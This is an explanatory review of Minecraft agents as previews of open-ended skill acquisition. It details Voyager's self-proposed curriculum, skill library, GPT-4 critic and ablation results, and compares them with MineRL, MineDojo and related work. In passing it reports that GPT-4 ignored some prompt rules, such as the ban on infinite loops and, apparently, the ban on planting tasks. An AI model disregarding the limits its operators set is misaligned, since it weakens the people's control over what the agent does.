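# Minecraft and Game-World Agents as Previews of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition

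## What is open-ended skill acquisition, and why study it in Minecraft?

Open-ended skill acquisition means continually learning new abilities without working towards a fixed final task. People do this all their lives, but engineers train most AI systems on a chosen task until the score stops rising, then move on. From 2023, several research groups tried to build programs that would keep learning new skills, often in the video game Minecraft. The two projects that drew the most attention were Voyager and Project Sid. Voyager was a single Minecraft player that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and picked its own tasks. In Project Sid, the start-up Altera filled Minecraft worlds with groups of AI players, some numbering a thousand or more. Their makers presented both projects as previews of machines that would keep acquiring skills, alone or in societies, with little human direction.

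### A definition

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness formally. A system is open-ended for a given observer if it produces a sequence of artifacts that is both novel and learnable to that observer. The artifacts might be aircraft designs, game strategies or the successive abilities of an agent. The observer uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ from those seen up to time $t$ is written $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance.

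Novelty means that, wherever the observer stops updating the model, some later artifact will always be harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

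Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise is no longer surprised. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise continues to surprise the observer, but it is not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

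Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions only up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, whose behaviour showed little that was new after about a month of training. No experiment can show that a system is open-ended without limit, because every experiment ends. Voyager's main runs ended after 160 prompting iterations, which are rounds in which the model writes code, runs it and reads the feedback.

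A fixed task normally falls outside the definition, because once an agent can fetch a diamond every time, an observer can predict what it will do. But Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it only ever played Go, because training against itself kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then learn from. They exclude language models on the grounds that a model trained on a fixed body of text cannot stay novel forever to an observer who has modelled that text. This makes it harder to call Voyager open-ended, since its every plan came from such a model. However, Hughes and colleagues allow that a language model might recombine what it knows in an open-ended way if something external checks the results. A game can do that by showing whether a program produces an iron pickaxe.

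### Minecraft's rules

Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks where players gather materials, craft tools, build, and fight or avoid monsters. The game gives them no score to maximise or storyline to follow, which is why *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents it as suited to open-ended research. The software also generates a new landscape for each world, so a player can carry over a method for finding iron but not a memorised route.

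Tools depend on one another in an order researchers call the tech tree: wood, stone, iron, diamond. The path to a diamond pickaxe starts with the player breaking up a tree by hand. One log makes four planks, and two planks make four sticks.

| Item | Ingredients | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks | Crafting of tools |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Mining stone, which drops as cobblestone |
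| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Mining iron ore |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone, then fuel | Smelting ore into iron ingots |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | Mining diamonds |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Mining obsidian |

Making a diamond pickaxe takes only three logs, eleven cobblestones, three pieces of iron, three diamonds and some fuel. The hard part is finding the materials and doing the steps in the right order. A player who hits diamond ore with a stone pickaxe destroys the ore and gets nothing. Memory also helps, because all four pickaxes in the chain need sticks, and an agent that keeps a working procedure for making them can reuse it at every level.

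The game continues well beyond the diamond. Players build a portal frame from obsidian to travel from the Overworld, where everyone starts, to the Nether, a dimension of lava and fire. There they collect blaze rods and ender pearls from two kinds of monster, blazes and Endermen, and combine them into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure with a portal that takes twelve eyes to open. This portal leads to the End, home of the Ender Dragon, which ten crystals on top of pillars keep healing. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) breaks the whole journey into thirteen dependent steps. Killing the dragon is the closest thing Minecraft has to winning, but the fight is optional and many players never attempt it.

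Even so, Minecraft has a finite number of items. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel et al., 2019) puts the item hierarchy at 371 unique items and estimates that one player would need several hundred hours to cover it. Counting the different items an agent has found, as the Voyager evaluation did, can therefore measure at most a finite kind of open-endedness. What players build with the blocks has no comparable limit, but it is much harder to score.

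### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move a character by itself. A language-model agent is a program in which a model repeatedly reads the state of an environment, chooses an action and reads the result. The model is called the base model, and the code, prompts, memory and tools around it are called the scaffold.

The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 only by sending it text and receiving text back. GPT-4's weights, the numbers set during training, stayed frozen while the agent ran, so whatever the agent learned had to be stored outside the model, in notes and program files. Researchers can therefore measure how much those files helped by removing them, running the agent again and comparing the results.

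Most of the agents covered here play Minecraft through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library. A Mineflayer program can read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and make the player walk to a point, dig a block or craft an item. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a short program that walks to a set of coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent writes such a program, runs it, and reads back a text report or an error message. The library contains no advice on what to do or in which order.

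Mineflayer simplifies perception and navigation. It reports the exact blocks around the player, including those behind solid rock, and an add-on plots routes around obstacles. A program using Mineflayer can therefore look up the location of nearby iron, which a human player would have to search for. An agent that plays through screen and keyboard gets only an image, so it has to recognise the ore, steer towards it, and hold the correct button until the block breaks.

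Some setups fall in between, such as those that show the agent an image of its surroundings but let it craft with a one-step command. Two agents that both "got a diamond" may therefore have done very different things, which is why Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager directly with agents that play from pixels.

### Before language models

Microsoft's Malmo platform opened Minecraft to AI researchers in 2016. Much of the work that followed used simplified versions of the game, with two-dimensional movement or small closed maps. The 2019 MineRL competition aimed to tackle the full game. Agents started at a random location with no items and had at most 15 minutes of game time to obtain a diamond. Guss and colleagues considered random exploration practically hopeless, so they supplied recordings of human play containing over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action the player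 took.

Entrants used reinforcement learning, imitation of the recordings, or a mixture. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agent saw an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a plain list of the relevant items it held. The organisers built the tech tree into the scoring by rewarding the agent the first time it obtained each prerequisite, with the amount doubling from one to the next. For the final round, the organisers retrained every entry from scratch using at most 8 million frames, or roughly 110 hours of play.

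Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, counted 662 submissions. None of the teams in the final got a diamond. The best agent reached the last prerequisite but one. (Other systems have since managed it: VPT, which learned from online videos, crafted diamond tools, and DreamerV3 collected diamonds by reinforcement learning from scratch.)

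Three years after the competition, MineDojo expanded the range from one task to thousands. Fan and colleagues assembled 1,581 tasks that software can check automatically and 1,560 creative ones, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. They also gathered some 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, several thousand wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts about the game. They trained a model on the videos to score how well a snippet of play matches a sentence, and used that score as a reward so they didn't have to write a new one for each task.

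They tested the method on only twelve short tasks. Agents dug a hole in 92% of attempts and hunted a cow in 84%, but they sheared a sheep in only 12% and never killed an Enderman, the creature whose pearls a player needs to reach the dragon. They also named killing the dragon from a bare-handed start as one of their "moonshot goals" and guessed that it would take hundreds of thousands of steps. Faldor and colleagues reached that goal in 2026, when their team of four agents, running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon and playing through Mineflayer, killed the dragon on the Easy setting after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

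In a small exercise in *MineDojo*, Fan and colleagues asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, how to make a gold pickaxe. Its answer put wood, stone, iron and gold in the right order but left out the crafting table, the furnace and all the pickaxes in between. A model trained on ordinary text could already roughly reproduce the order that MineRL's organisers had to build into their rewards. Fan and colleagues did not give such hints to their own agent, but Voyager used this kind of knowledge a year later. That makes it harder to separate what the Voyager agent learned in the game from what was already in GPT-4's training data.

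### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Wang and colleagues called Voyager "a starting point to develop powerful generalist agents without tuning the model parameters". Jim Fan, the NVIDIA researcher who advised the project, went further in interviews. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted him on "a new paradigm" in which running code replaces training and the collection of skills replaces the trained model. On the podcast that NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* is based on, he described agents as models that act, see the consequences and then improve themselves.

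People outside the Voyager project thought it mattered beyond games. The MineDojo web page for Voyager quotes a line by Will Knight in WIRED suggesting that the technology behind ChatGPT "could automate many workplace tasks". Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind cited Voyager as "an early example" of self-improvement that builds on a language model without changing its parameters.

Altera's paper *Project Sid: Many-agent simulations toward AI civilization* (2024) describes groups of agents that took up specialised roles and changed collective rules. In its announcement, Altera, which had a product to promote, predicted that agent civilization would cross a threshold and "not only be self-sustaining but self-improving". On Slashdot, under *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*, one reader made the reasonable objection that Minecraft has no rule for founding a religion and gives no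 benefit to a player who joins one, and doubted that the agents' religion had any meaningful cause or effect.

These statements bundle together four claims, each of which needs its own test:

1. Agents would set their own tasks. The test is whether an agent's choices serve it better than a random order or a list written by a person.
2. They would accumulate reusable skills. A stored procedure counts if it helps later, on a task or in a world for which the agent did not write it.
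3. They would improve themselves by doing so. The agent has to become more capable because of its own earlier activity. A higher score after someone swaps in a newer base model is progress of another kind.
4. They would organise in large groups. The agents should divide work and keep to rules that nobody scripted, and the group should achieve something that the same agents could not achieve separately.

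An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. The team that killed the dragon in 2026 divided the work without assigned roles and reused tools it had written, but the researchers had chosen its goal.

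## How did Voyager choose its own tasks and keep its own skills?

Voyager ran as a loop in which GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program to carry it out, and judged whether the program had worked. Each job had its own prompt. To reduce the amount of text, Wang and colleagues sent a complete new prompt every time instead of continuing a conversation. GPT-4 therefore had no information about earlier events except what the scaffold copied into the prompt.

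The pseudocode in the paper's appendix comes down to seven steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task, given the agent's state and the lists of tasks it has completed and failed.
2. The scaffold searches the skill library, a growing store of programs, for ones that may help.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task.
4. The scaffold runs the program in the game and collects the agent's new state, a chat log and any error messages.
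5. GPT-4, under a different prompt, decides whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to change.
6. After a failure, the loop goes back to step 2 with this feedback, for at most four rounds in all.
7. After a success, the scaffold stores the program as a skill and lists the task as completed. After four failed rounds it lists the task as failed and stores nothing.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one prompting iteration. In a run of 160 iterations, Voyager could therefore attempt 160 tasks if every program worked the first time, but only 40 if every program failed.

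GPT-3.5, a cheaper OpenAI model, did supporting work such as answering questions about the game and describing finished programs. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero for every job except proposing tasks. For that job, they set GPT-4's temperature to 0.1 to encourage variety.

### Proposing a task

In 2023 slides for a robotics course at UT Austin, Voyager co-author Yuqi Xie shows a person giving an agent a task, praising it, and giving it the next one. Xie then asks, "Why not let the agent propose the task itself?" Voyager did this with an automatic curriculum, a procedure that picks the agent's next task based on its current state and its past successes and failures.

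The curriculum prompt asks GPT-4 to act as a mentor to the player. It opens with the player's goal, which is "to discover as many diverse things as possible", complete a wide range of tasks and play Minecraft better than anyone else. GPT-4 must write out its reasoning about the player's progress, then name a single task in a short form such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". The task should be new and interesting, but achievable with the player's current materials and skills. GPT-4 may repeat a task only when the player needs more of some material.

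Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search, a family of algorithms that reward a program for behaving differently from before. Those algorithms need a measure of difference, whereas Voyager relied on GPT-4 to judge which tasks would be new and feasible. GPT-4 based its judgment on the lists of past tasks, the player's state and its knowledge of Minecraft, without calculating a task's novelty or difficulty. For instance, an agent that starts in a desert should learn to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

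This also meant that GPT-4's mistakes about Minecraft became the agent's goals. The curriculum sometimes included making a copper sword or a copper chestplate, though the game had neither. The agent could waste four rounds on such a task before the scaffold moved it to the failed list, which GPT-4 saw labeled as tasks that are too hard. The curriculum could still return to a failed task later, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage.

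GPT-4 did not see the full state of the player from the start. The scaffold followed a warm-up schedule, which added information as the agent completed more tasks:

| Tasks completed | Information added to the curriculum prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Basic inventory (logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords, axes), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
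| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Other blocks seen recently, type of landscape |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, answers to questions about the game |

"Nearby" means within 32 blocks. Wang and colleagues wanted the agent to start with basic skills and move on to more varied ones, and the schedule encourages this. A model that sees only logs, planks and stone is unlikely to suggest hunting a cow. Almost everything on the first list also belongs to the wood and stone levels of the tech tree. The example answer in the prompt even gives a first task, which is to get a wood log because the inventory is empty. GPT-4 chose the tasks, but people had set up the early part of the run so that the sensible choice was easy to see.

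The last row of the table refers to a question-and-answer step. GPT-3.5 wrote five to ten questions about the player's situation, such as which ores the player could find in a sparse jungle, and attached a concept to each. The scaffold could use the concept to look up a Minecraft wiki page for GPT-3.5 to answer from. Wang and colleagues call the wiki optional because GPT-3.5 already had a good understanding of the game. They expected such a reference to matter more in a domain missing from the model's training data.

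### Finding old programs and writing a new one

Before GPT-4 wrote any code, the scaffold searched the skill library for programs that might help. It compared texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The library stored each skill with an embedding of a short description of what the program does. For a new task, GPT-3.5 first wrote a general suggestion for how to approach it. The scaffold combined the suggestion with any feedback from the last round, computed an embedding of the result, and fetched the five skills whose descriptions had the most similar embeddings. Because the search included feedback, a second attempt at the same task could retrieve different programs.

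Wang and colleagues tested the search on 309 samples. The relevant skill came first in 80.2% of them and was among the top five in 96.5%. They do not explain how they decided which skill was relevant, so the figures are hard to interpret beyond showing that the search rarely missed.

GPT-4 then received the five programs along with the task, the suggestion and the player's state. From the second round on, it also received its previous program and information about what had gone wrong. Before writing code, it had to explain why the previous program had failed, if there was one, and write a plan. Its instructions were to write programs that later programs could reuse, give them names that made clear what they did, and have them check for the items they needed instead of assuming that the player had them.

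GPT-4 received two kinds of feedback on its programs. The first was a chat log of progress messages, most of them built into the routines that Wang and colleagues supplied. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had written a program to craft a stone shovel, but the chat messages showed that the player needed two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4 then added steps to mine a wood log and turn it into planks. The second kind was error messages from the program. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, it got an error because no such item existed, so in the next round it used acacia planks to craft an ordinary wooden axe.

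### Deciding whether a task was done

A program can run without errors and still fail at its task, so the loop needed a test of success. Fan and colleagues had written automatic checks in advance for *MineDojo*, but nobody could do that for tasks the agent had yet to invent. Wang and colleagues instead used self-verification, in which a separate prompt had GPT-4 act as a critic and judge whether the agent had completed its task. GPT-4 returned its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, advice for the next round.

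After the program had run, the critic received the task, the suggestion for completing it and most of the player's current state, but not the chat log, the program or the player's state before the run. It judged most tasks by the inventory, guided by worked examples that Wang and colleagues wrote into the prompt. If the task is to mine three wood logs, two oak logs and two spruce logs count as success because the player may exceed the target. Rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate.

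These clues are reasonable, but they can mislead in both directions. Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. Conversely, a player already carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight would pass the zombie test without meeting another zombie, and the scaffold would store whatever program had just run. The curriculum made this less likely, since GPT-4 normally received the inventory when it chose the task and was supposed to avoid repeats.

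Voyager's critic only partly provides the external check that Hughes and colleagues had in mind. The game supplied the inventory, but the same model that had set the task and written the program also judged whether the inventory showed that the task was complete.

### From a task to a stored skill

One of the five programs that Wang and colleagues print in their appendix smelts raw iron into ingots, and it shows how a skill enters the library. In the curriculum's format, the task would read "Smelt 5 raw iron". The program that GPT-4 wrote for it goes through these steps:

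1. It looks for a furnace in the player's inventory.
2. If there is none, it calls `craftFurnace`, a skill that the agent had stored earlier.
3. It checks the four positions next to the player for one that contains only air, and gives up with a message if all four are occupied.
4. It places the furnace there with the supplied routine `placeItem`.
5. It calls another supplied routine, `smeltItem`, to smelt five pieces of raw iron with coal as the fuel.
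6. It posts a chat message that the work is done.

For each piece of iron, `smeltItem` puts fuel and ore into the furnace, waits 12 seconds and takes out the result. For smelting tasks, the prompt requires the critic only to check the inventory. Once the critic finds the ingots, the scaffold keeps the program.

GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, leaving out the function's name and its chat messages, and the scaffold stores the program under the embedding of that description. If the agent later needs an iron tool, a search for ways to get iron ingots should bring this program back, and GPT-4 can call it in one line of the new program instead of rewriting the furnace-making step. Wang and colleagues expected simple skills to add up to complex ones in this way. They also expected the stored programs to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose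 old abilities when it trains on new ones, because a saved program doesn't change when the agent writes another.

Three of the five printed programs, including the smelting program, call an earlier skill. The one for making planks calls a skill that mines a log, and the one for catching fish calls a skill that makes a fishing rod. The remaining two, which fill a bucket with water and mine a kind of deep stone, use only functions that people wrote.

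The printed programs also show how a skill could pass the test and still be unreliable. The plank program checks the inventory for a log and records its type so that it can make planks of the same wood. If it finds no log, it mines one but doesn't record the type, so it then tries to craft planks of an undefined kind, which cannot work. The mistake does no harm when the player already has a log, which is probably why the program got into the library. The smelting program has a milder version of the same weakness. It checks for a furnace but not for iron or coal, although GPT-4 had instructions to check for everything a program needs.

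The pseudocode never retests or removes a stored skill. A later program that called a faulty skill would produce an error, and GPT-4 would have up to three more rounds to work around it.

The prompt asked GPT-4 for reusable functions but made it hard to write general ones, because every function had to take the player as its only input. A skill could not accept a number or the name of a material, so GPT-4 fixed these when it wrote the program. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research (2026)*, a developer's notes on the published code, lists one skill for mining eight cobblestones and another for mining ten, and separate skills for killing one pig and two. The supplied routine `mineBlock`, by contrast, accepts any type of block and any number. A large skill count can therefore include many small variations on the same ability. Zhao and colleagues, who built a later Minecraft agent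 called STEVE, put Voyager's library at 172 skills. A single run of 160 iterations could not produce that many, so the count must come from a longer run or from several runs.

MineDojo's code on GitHub lets a user load a skill library saved from one run into a new run and give the agent a goal, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. The user sets the goal in place of the automatic curriculum. GPT-4 then breaks the goal into smaller tasks, and the agent works through them with the saved skills. MineDojo warns in its instructions that the breakdown is occasionally illogical and advises the user to run it again if the steps look wrong.

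### What people supplied

GPT-4 wrote the skills, but it wrote them on top of routines that already did much of the work in the game:

| Routine | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exploreUntil` | Moves in a given direction until it finds what the program is looking for or time runs out |
| `mineBlock` | Finds blocks of a named type within 32 blocks, then mines and collects them |
| `craftItem` | Walks to a crafting table and crafts a named item |
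| `smeltItem` | Walks to a furnace, adds fuel and ore, and takes out the result |
| `placeItem` | Places a named block at a given position |
| `killMob` | Attacks the nearest creature of a named type and collects what it drops |
| `getItemFromChest`, `depositItemIntoChest` | Move items between the player and a chest |

The prompt instructed GPT-4 to use these instead of the more basic Mineflayer commands. To get iron ore, a program had to equip the right pickaxe, explore until ore was within range, and call `mineBlock`, which worked out the path and did the digging. In a fight, GPT-4 chose the opponent and the weapon, and `killMob` used an existing Mineflayer add-on to carry out the combat.

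`craftItem` also looked up the recipe, so GPT-4 had to name an item that exists but didn't have to remember its ingredients. If some were missing, the chat log listed which ones and how many. A model with incomplete knowledge of Minecraft could therefore learn a pickaxe's ingredients by trying to craft one. By 2026, some Minecraft agents worked without such supplied routines.

The prompts contained more knowledge of the game. In the comments on the example code, Wang and colleagues explained that iron ore is usually underground and that pigs are usually on the surface. One of the critic's examples gives the ingredients of a wooden pickaxe, and another includes the fact that mining iron ore yields raw iron. A person could learn all of this quickly, but the agent got it from the researchers rather than from experience.

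Some rules kept the agent from exploiting the software. Mineflayer can find blocks through solid rock, so the prompt limited searches to 32 blocks and added "Do not cheat." Other rules banned infinite loops and recursive functions, which could have stalled a run. GPT-4 didn't follow all of these rules. The fishing program explores until it finds water, with no limit on tries, so it would never finish in a place without water.

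Wang and colleagues also made the game more forgiving. When the player died, it revived near the closest ground and kept its inventory, which it would have dropped in an ordinary survival game. After each program, the scaffold picked up the player's crafting table and furnace. Users following the MineDojo instructions also create the world in Creative mode, on the Peaceful setting and with cheats allowed. Creative mode normally gives players unlimited materials, and most monsters do not appear on Peaceful. The paper's experiments probably did not keep these settings throughout, because the agents gathered their materials step by step and collected bones, rotten flesh and gunpowder, which mostly come from monsters.

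Once the loop was running, it was still automatic, and nobody chose the individual tasks or corrected the code in the main experiments. But the agent was learning to combine actions prepared in advance, in a world where mistakes did little more than waste time.

### The tasks Voyager could not choose

The curriculum prompt set as broad a goal as possible, but its last rule narrowed that goal. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid tasks that need information beyond the player's status to verify. Their examples were placing four torches and digging a hole of a certain size. They thought someone would have to confirm these by looking at the screen, and the GPT-4 they had access to could read only text. The rule excluded all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

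The ban covered tasks, not actions, so a program could still place a furnace to smelt iron. But the agent could no longer choose building, the part of Minecraft without a finite list of results, as its goal. It could not decide to build a Nether portal, for example, unless GPT-4 treated the portal as part of another task. The remaining tasks, such as mining, crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping, mostly leave an item in the inventory as evidence.

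Voyager could have checked some of these tasks by using more of the game's data. Mineflayer can report which block is at any position, so a program could count torches or measure a small hole without seeing the screen. A trade changes the inventory, which the critic could already read. But the critic worked from a short summary that listed nearby blocks only by name, without counts or positions. Adding those details would have let it check torches and holes. It would have helped less with a haunted house, where success depends on how the result looks to a person.

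Some of the restrictions had reasons other than verification. Building tasks are too hard for the player, according to the prompt for GPT-3.5's questions. Another rule barred GPT-4 from suggesting a shelter, even at night, because the player should explore and not stay in one place. The ban on planting was incomplete. The critic's prompt includes a worked example of how to check that the player has planted a wheat seed, and *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* lists a stored skill called `plantOakSapling`. Either GPT-4 sometimes ignored the ban, or some published skills came from a version of the prompt without it.

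Wang and colleagues also tried having people take over where the system was weakest. In one setup, a person acted as the critic, looking at what the agent had built and telling GPT-4 what was wrong with it. In another, a person acted as the curriculum, breaking a building project into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager built a Nether portal and a house. GPT-4 could evidently write the code for such structures, at least in small steps, when a person checked whether the blocks were in the right place.

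## What did Voyager learn, and what did its language model already know?

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager in only three runs of 160 prompting iterations each. The agent found 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63, and made a diamond tool in one run. Judging by that run's item list, the tool was a sword.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three language-model agents that others had designed for text tasks. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning between actions. Reflexion adds written reflections on earlier mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a large goal into smaller ones. None worked in Minecraft without changes, so the team adapted them and told each one to explore the world and get as many items as possible. The tool columns below give the average number of iterations each agent needed, with the spread between runs.

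| Agent | Items in each run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | never |
| Voyager without its skill library | not listed | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | never |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (one run) |

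ReAct and Reflexion made little progress. One Reflexion run produced a crafting table, but the two agents otherwise collected mostly dirt, sand, seeds and logs. Voyager's totals include some near-duplicates, since oak, spruce and birch planks count as three items, but they also include cooked fish, a clock, a full set of iron armour and an ender pearl.

Voyager's best-known result is that it reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents. That figure is for wooden tools, which took AutoGPT an average of 92 iterations and Voyager 6. The lead falls to 8.5 times for stone tools and 6.4 times for iron tools.

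One slow run probably raised AutoGPT's average of 135 iterations for iron tools considerably. Wang and colleagues report that all three runs made wooden, stone and iron tools, but the items from one run include no tools. The reported spread of 103 iterations for iron tools is also impossible if every run stopped at 160, because three runs with that average could then have a spread of about 43 at most. Perhaps the slow run continued past the limit until it had made the tools.

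AutoGPT was also handicapped because it treated a sub-goal as complete whenever the program ran without an error, so it could move on from a failed task. Even without its skill library, Voyager was about 13 times faster than AutoGPT at making wooden tools and almost 5 times faster at making iron ones, so most of the headline speed-up did not come from stored skills.

### Removing one part at a time

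Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments in which they removed or replaced one component of Voyager to measure what it contributed.

Replacing the automatic curriculum with random choices cut the number of items the agent obtained by 93%, to about four. The random version drew each task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so an agent with an empty inventory might have to make a diamond sword. The result confirms that the order of tasks matters in Minecraft. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 chose well, because a simple rule, such as picking at random among items the agent already had the ingredients for, would have avoided many of the hopeless tasks.

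A list of tasks written by a person also did worse than the automatic curriculum. But this list had only ten tasks, from mining three logs to mining one diamond. An agent that completed all ten would have ended up with about a dozen kinds of item, plus whatever it picked up on the way, so the list was bound to produce less variety. A fairer comparison would have used a long list written by an experienced player to collect as many different items as possible.

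Removing self-verification reduced the number of items by 73%, to about 17. Part of this loss may have come from wasted time. Without a critic to say that a task was complete, the agent went through all four rounds of code-writing on every task, even if the first program had worked, so it could attempt only 40 tasks in a run. The experiment doesn't separate the value of GPT-4's judgement from the value of stopping early.

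The choice of base model mattered about as much. Voyager found about 11 items when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, and 5.7 times as many when GPT-4 wrote them. GPT-4 set the tasks and judged the results in both versions, so the gap comes from code-writing alone. Switching to a slightly later version of GPT-4 made little difference.

The agent without a skill library kept up at first but tended to stop finding new items later in a run. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of simple skills that the agent could have used to build harder ones.

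Most of these components depend on abilities that GPT-4 had before the run began. To some extent, it could already put tasks in a sensible order, judge from an inventory whether a task was finished, and write JavaScript. The lists of past tasks gave it new information during the run, but the agent stored new abilities only in the skill library.

### Testing the skill library in a new world

Wang and colleagues tested whether those abilities were useful elsewhere by emptying the player's inventory, moving the player to a new world and setting four tasks. None of the four items appears in the lists from the three main runs. GPT-4 broke each task into steps, and each agent had three attempts of up to 50 iterations. The table gives the average number of iterations and, in brackets, the number of successful attempts.

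| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) |

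Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 of 12 without it. GPT-4 could evidently write nearly everything these tasks required from scratch, given the supplied routines and feedback from the game.

The library made the agent faster, cutting the average for the diamond pickaxe from 36 iterations to 19 and the averages for the other three tasks by 22% to 40%. The compass result is the most convincing because attempts with the same version differed by only a few iterations. The library also helped AutoGPT, which had not written it, go from no successes to four. Voyager's stored skills therefore meet the test of helping on tasks and in worlds they were not written for.

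In the tech-tree runs, by contrast, only the version with the library made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of its three runs. That doesn't show that Voyager needed the library to make one. If the library had no effect and one of the six runs happened to succeed, there would be an even chance that it was one of the three with the library.

The new-world test also counts against that conclusion. There, the version without a library made a diamond pickaxe in two of its three attempts, each within 50 iterations. It was capable of getting diamonds when someone asked for them. In the tech-tree runs, GPT-4 was choosing tasks for variety, and nothing told it to look for diamonds in particular. The instruction probably explains part of the gap for the full version too, which took 102 iterations to reach a diamond tool on its own and 19 to make a diamond pickaxe on request. (In the second case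 it also started with a finished library.)

In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) reran Voyager with a later version of GPT-4. Voyager obtained diamonds in two of three runs, after 113 steps on average. Adding diamonds and the paper's other test items to the curriculum reduced the average to 75 steps but didn't change the success rate. So Voyager could get diamonds, though not reliably, and telling it to look for them seemed to help it get them sooner.

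### Learning and recall

An agent learns when it gains something from its own activity in the game, and it recalls when it uses what the base model took in during training. Voyager did both. The number of items it found doesn't separate the two, because an agent can make an iron ingot either by working out how to smelt iron or by recalling smelting guides from its model's training data.

The version of Voyager without a skill library comes closest to measuring what the language model could recall, though it also had human help in its prompts and routines. It could learn from error messages during a task but saved no programs afterwards. Recall and human help were enough for 11 successes in 12 attempts at the four new-world tasks. The skills Voyager had learned in earlier runs raised that to 12 and shortened the route.

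GPT-4 recalled some facts about Minecraft incorrectly. For instance, it tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although cobblestone does not burn in the game. Feedback from the game could correct such a mistake, but GPT-4's weights stayed frozen, so the correction lasted only if it became part of a stored program.

In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of written knowledge more directly. Their agent, built at about the same time as Voyager, used GPT-3.5 to split a goal such as "obtain a diamond" into a tree of smaller goals. A language model then planned a sequence of actions for each smaller goal, and human-written scripts carried out the actions.

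They added components one after another and played 40 games with each version. Every game lasted at most ten minutes.

| Version | Made an iron pickaxe | Obtained a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| Goals split into smaller goals | 2.5% | 0% |
| Feedback from the game added | 20% | 5% |
| Wiki text and recipes added | 57.5% | 35% |
| Memory of successful plans added | 95% | 67.5% |

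Without outside text, the agent found a diamond in two of 40 games. With wiki pages and recipes, it found one in 14. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to knowing that diamonds are more common at certain depths. A player who doesn't know this could spend many hours digging in the wrong place.

Memory raised the total to 27 games. After the agent reached a goal, the scaffold saved the actions that had worked, and a language model later summarised several of these records into a general plan. In this experiment, learning from play helped about as much as the wiki did.

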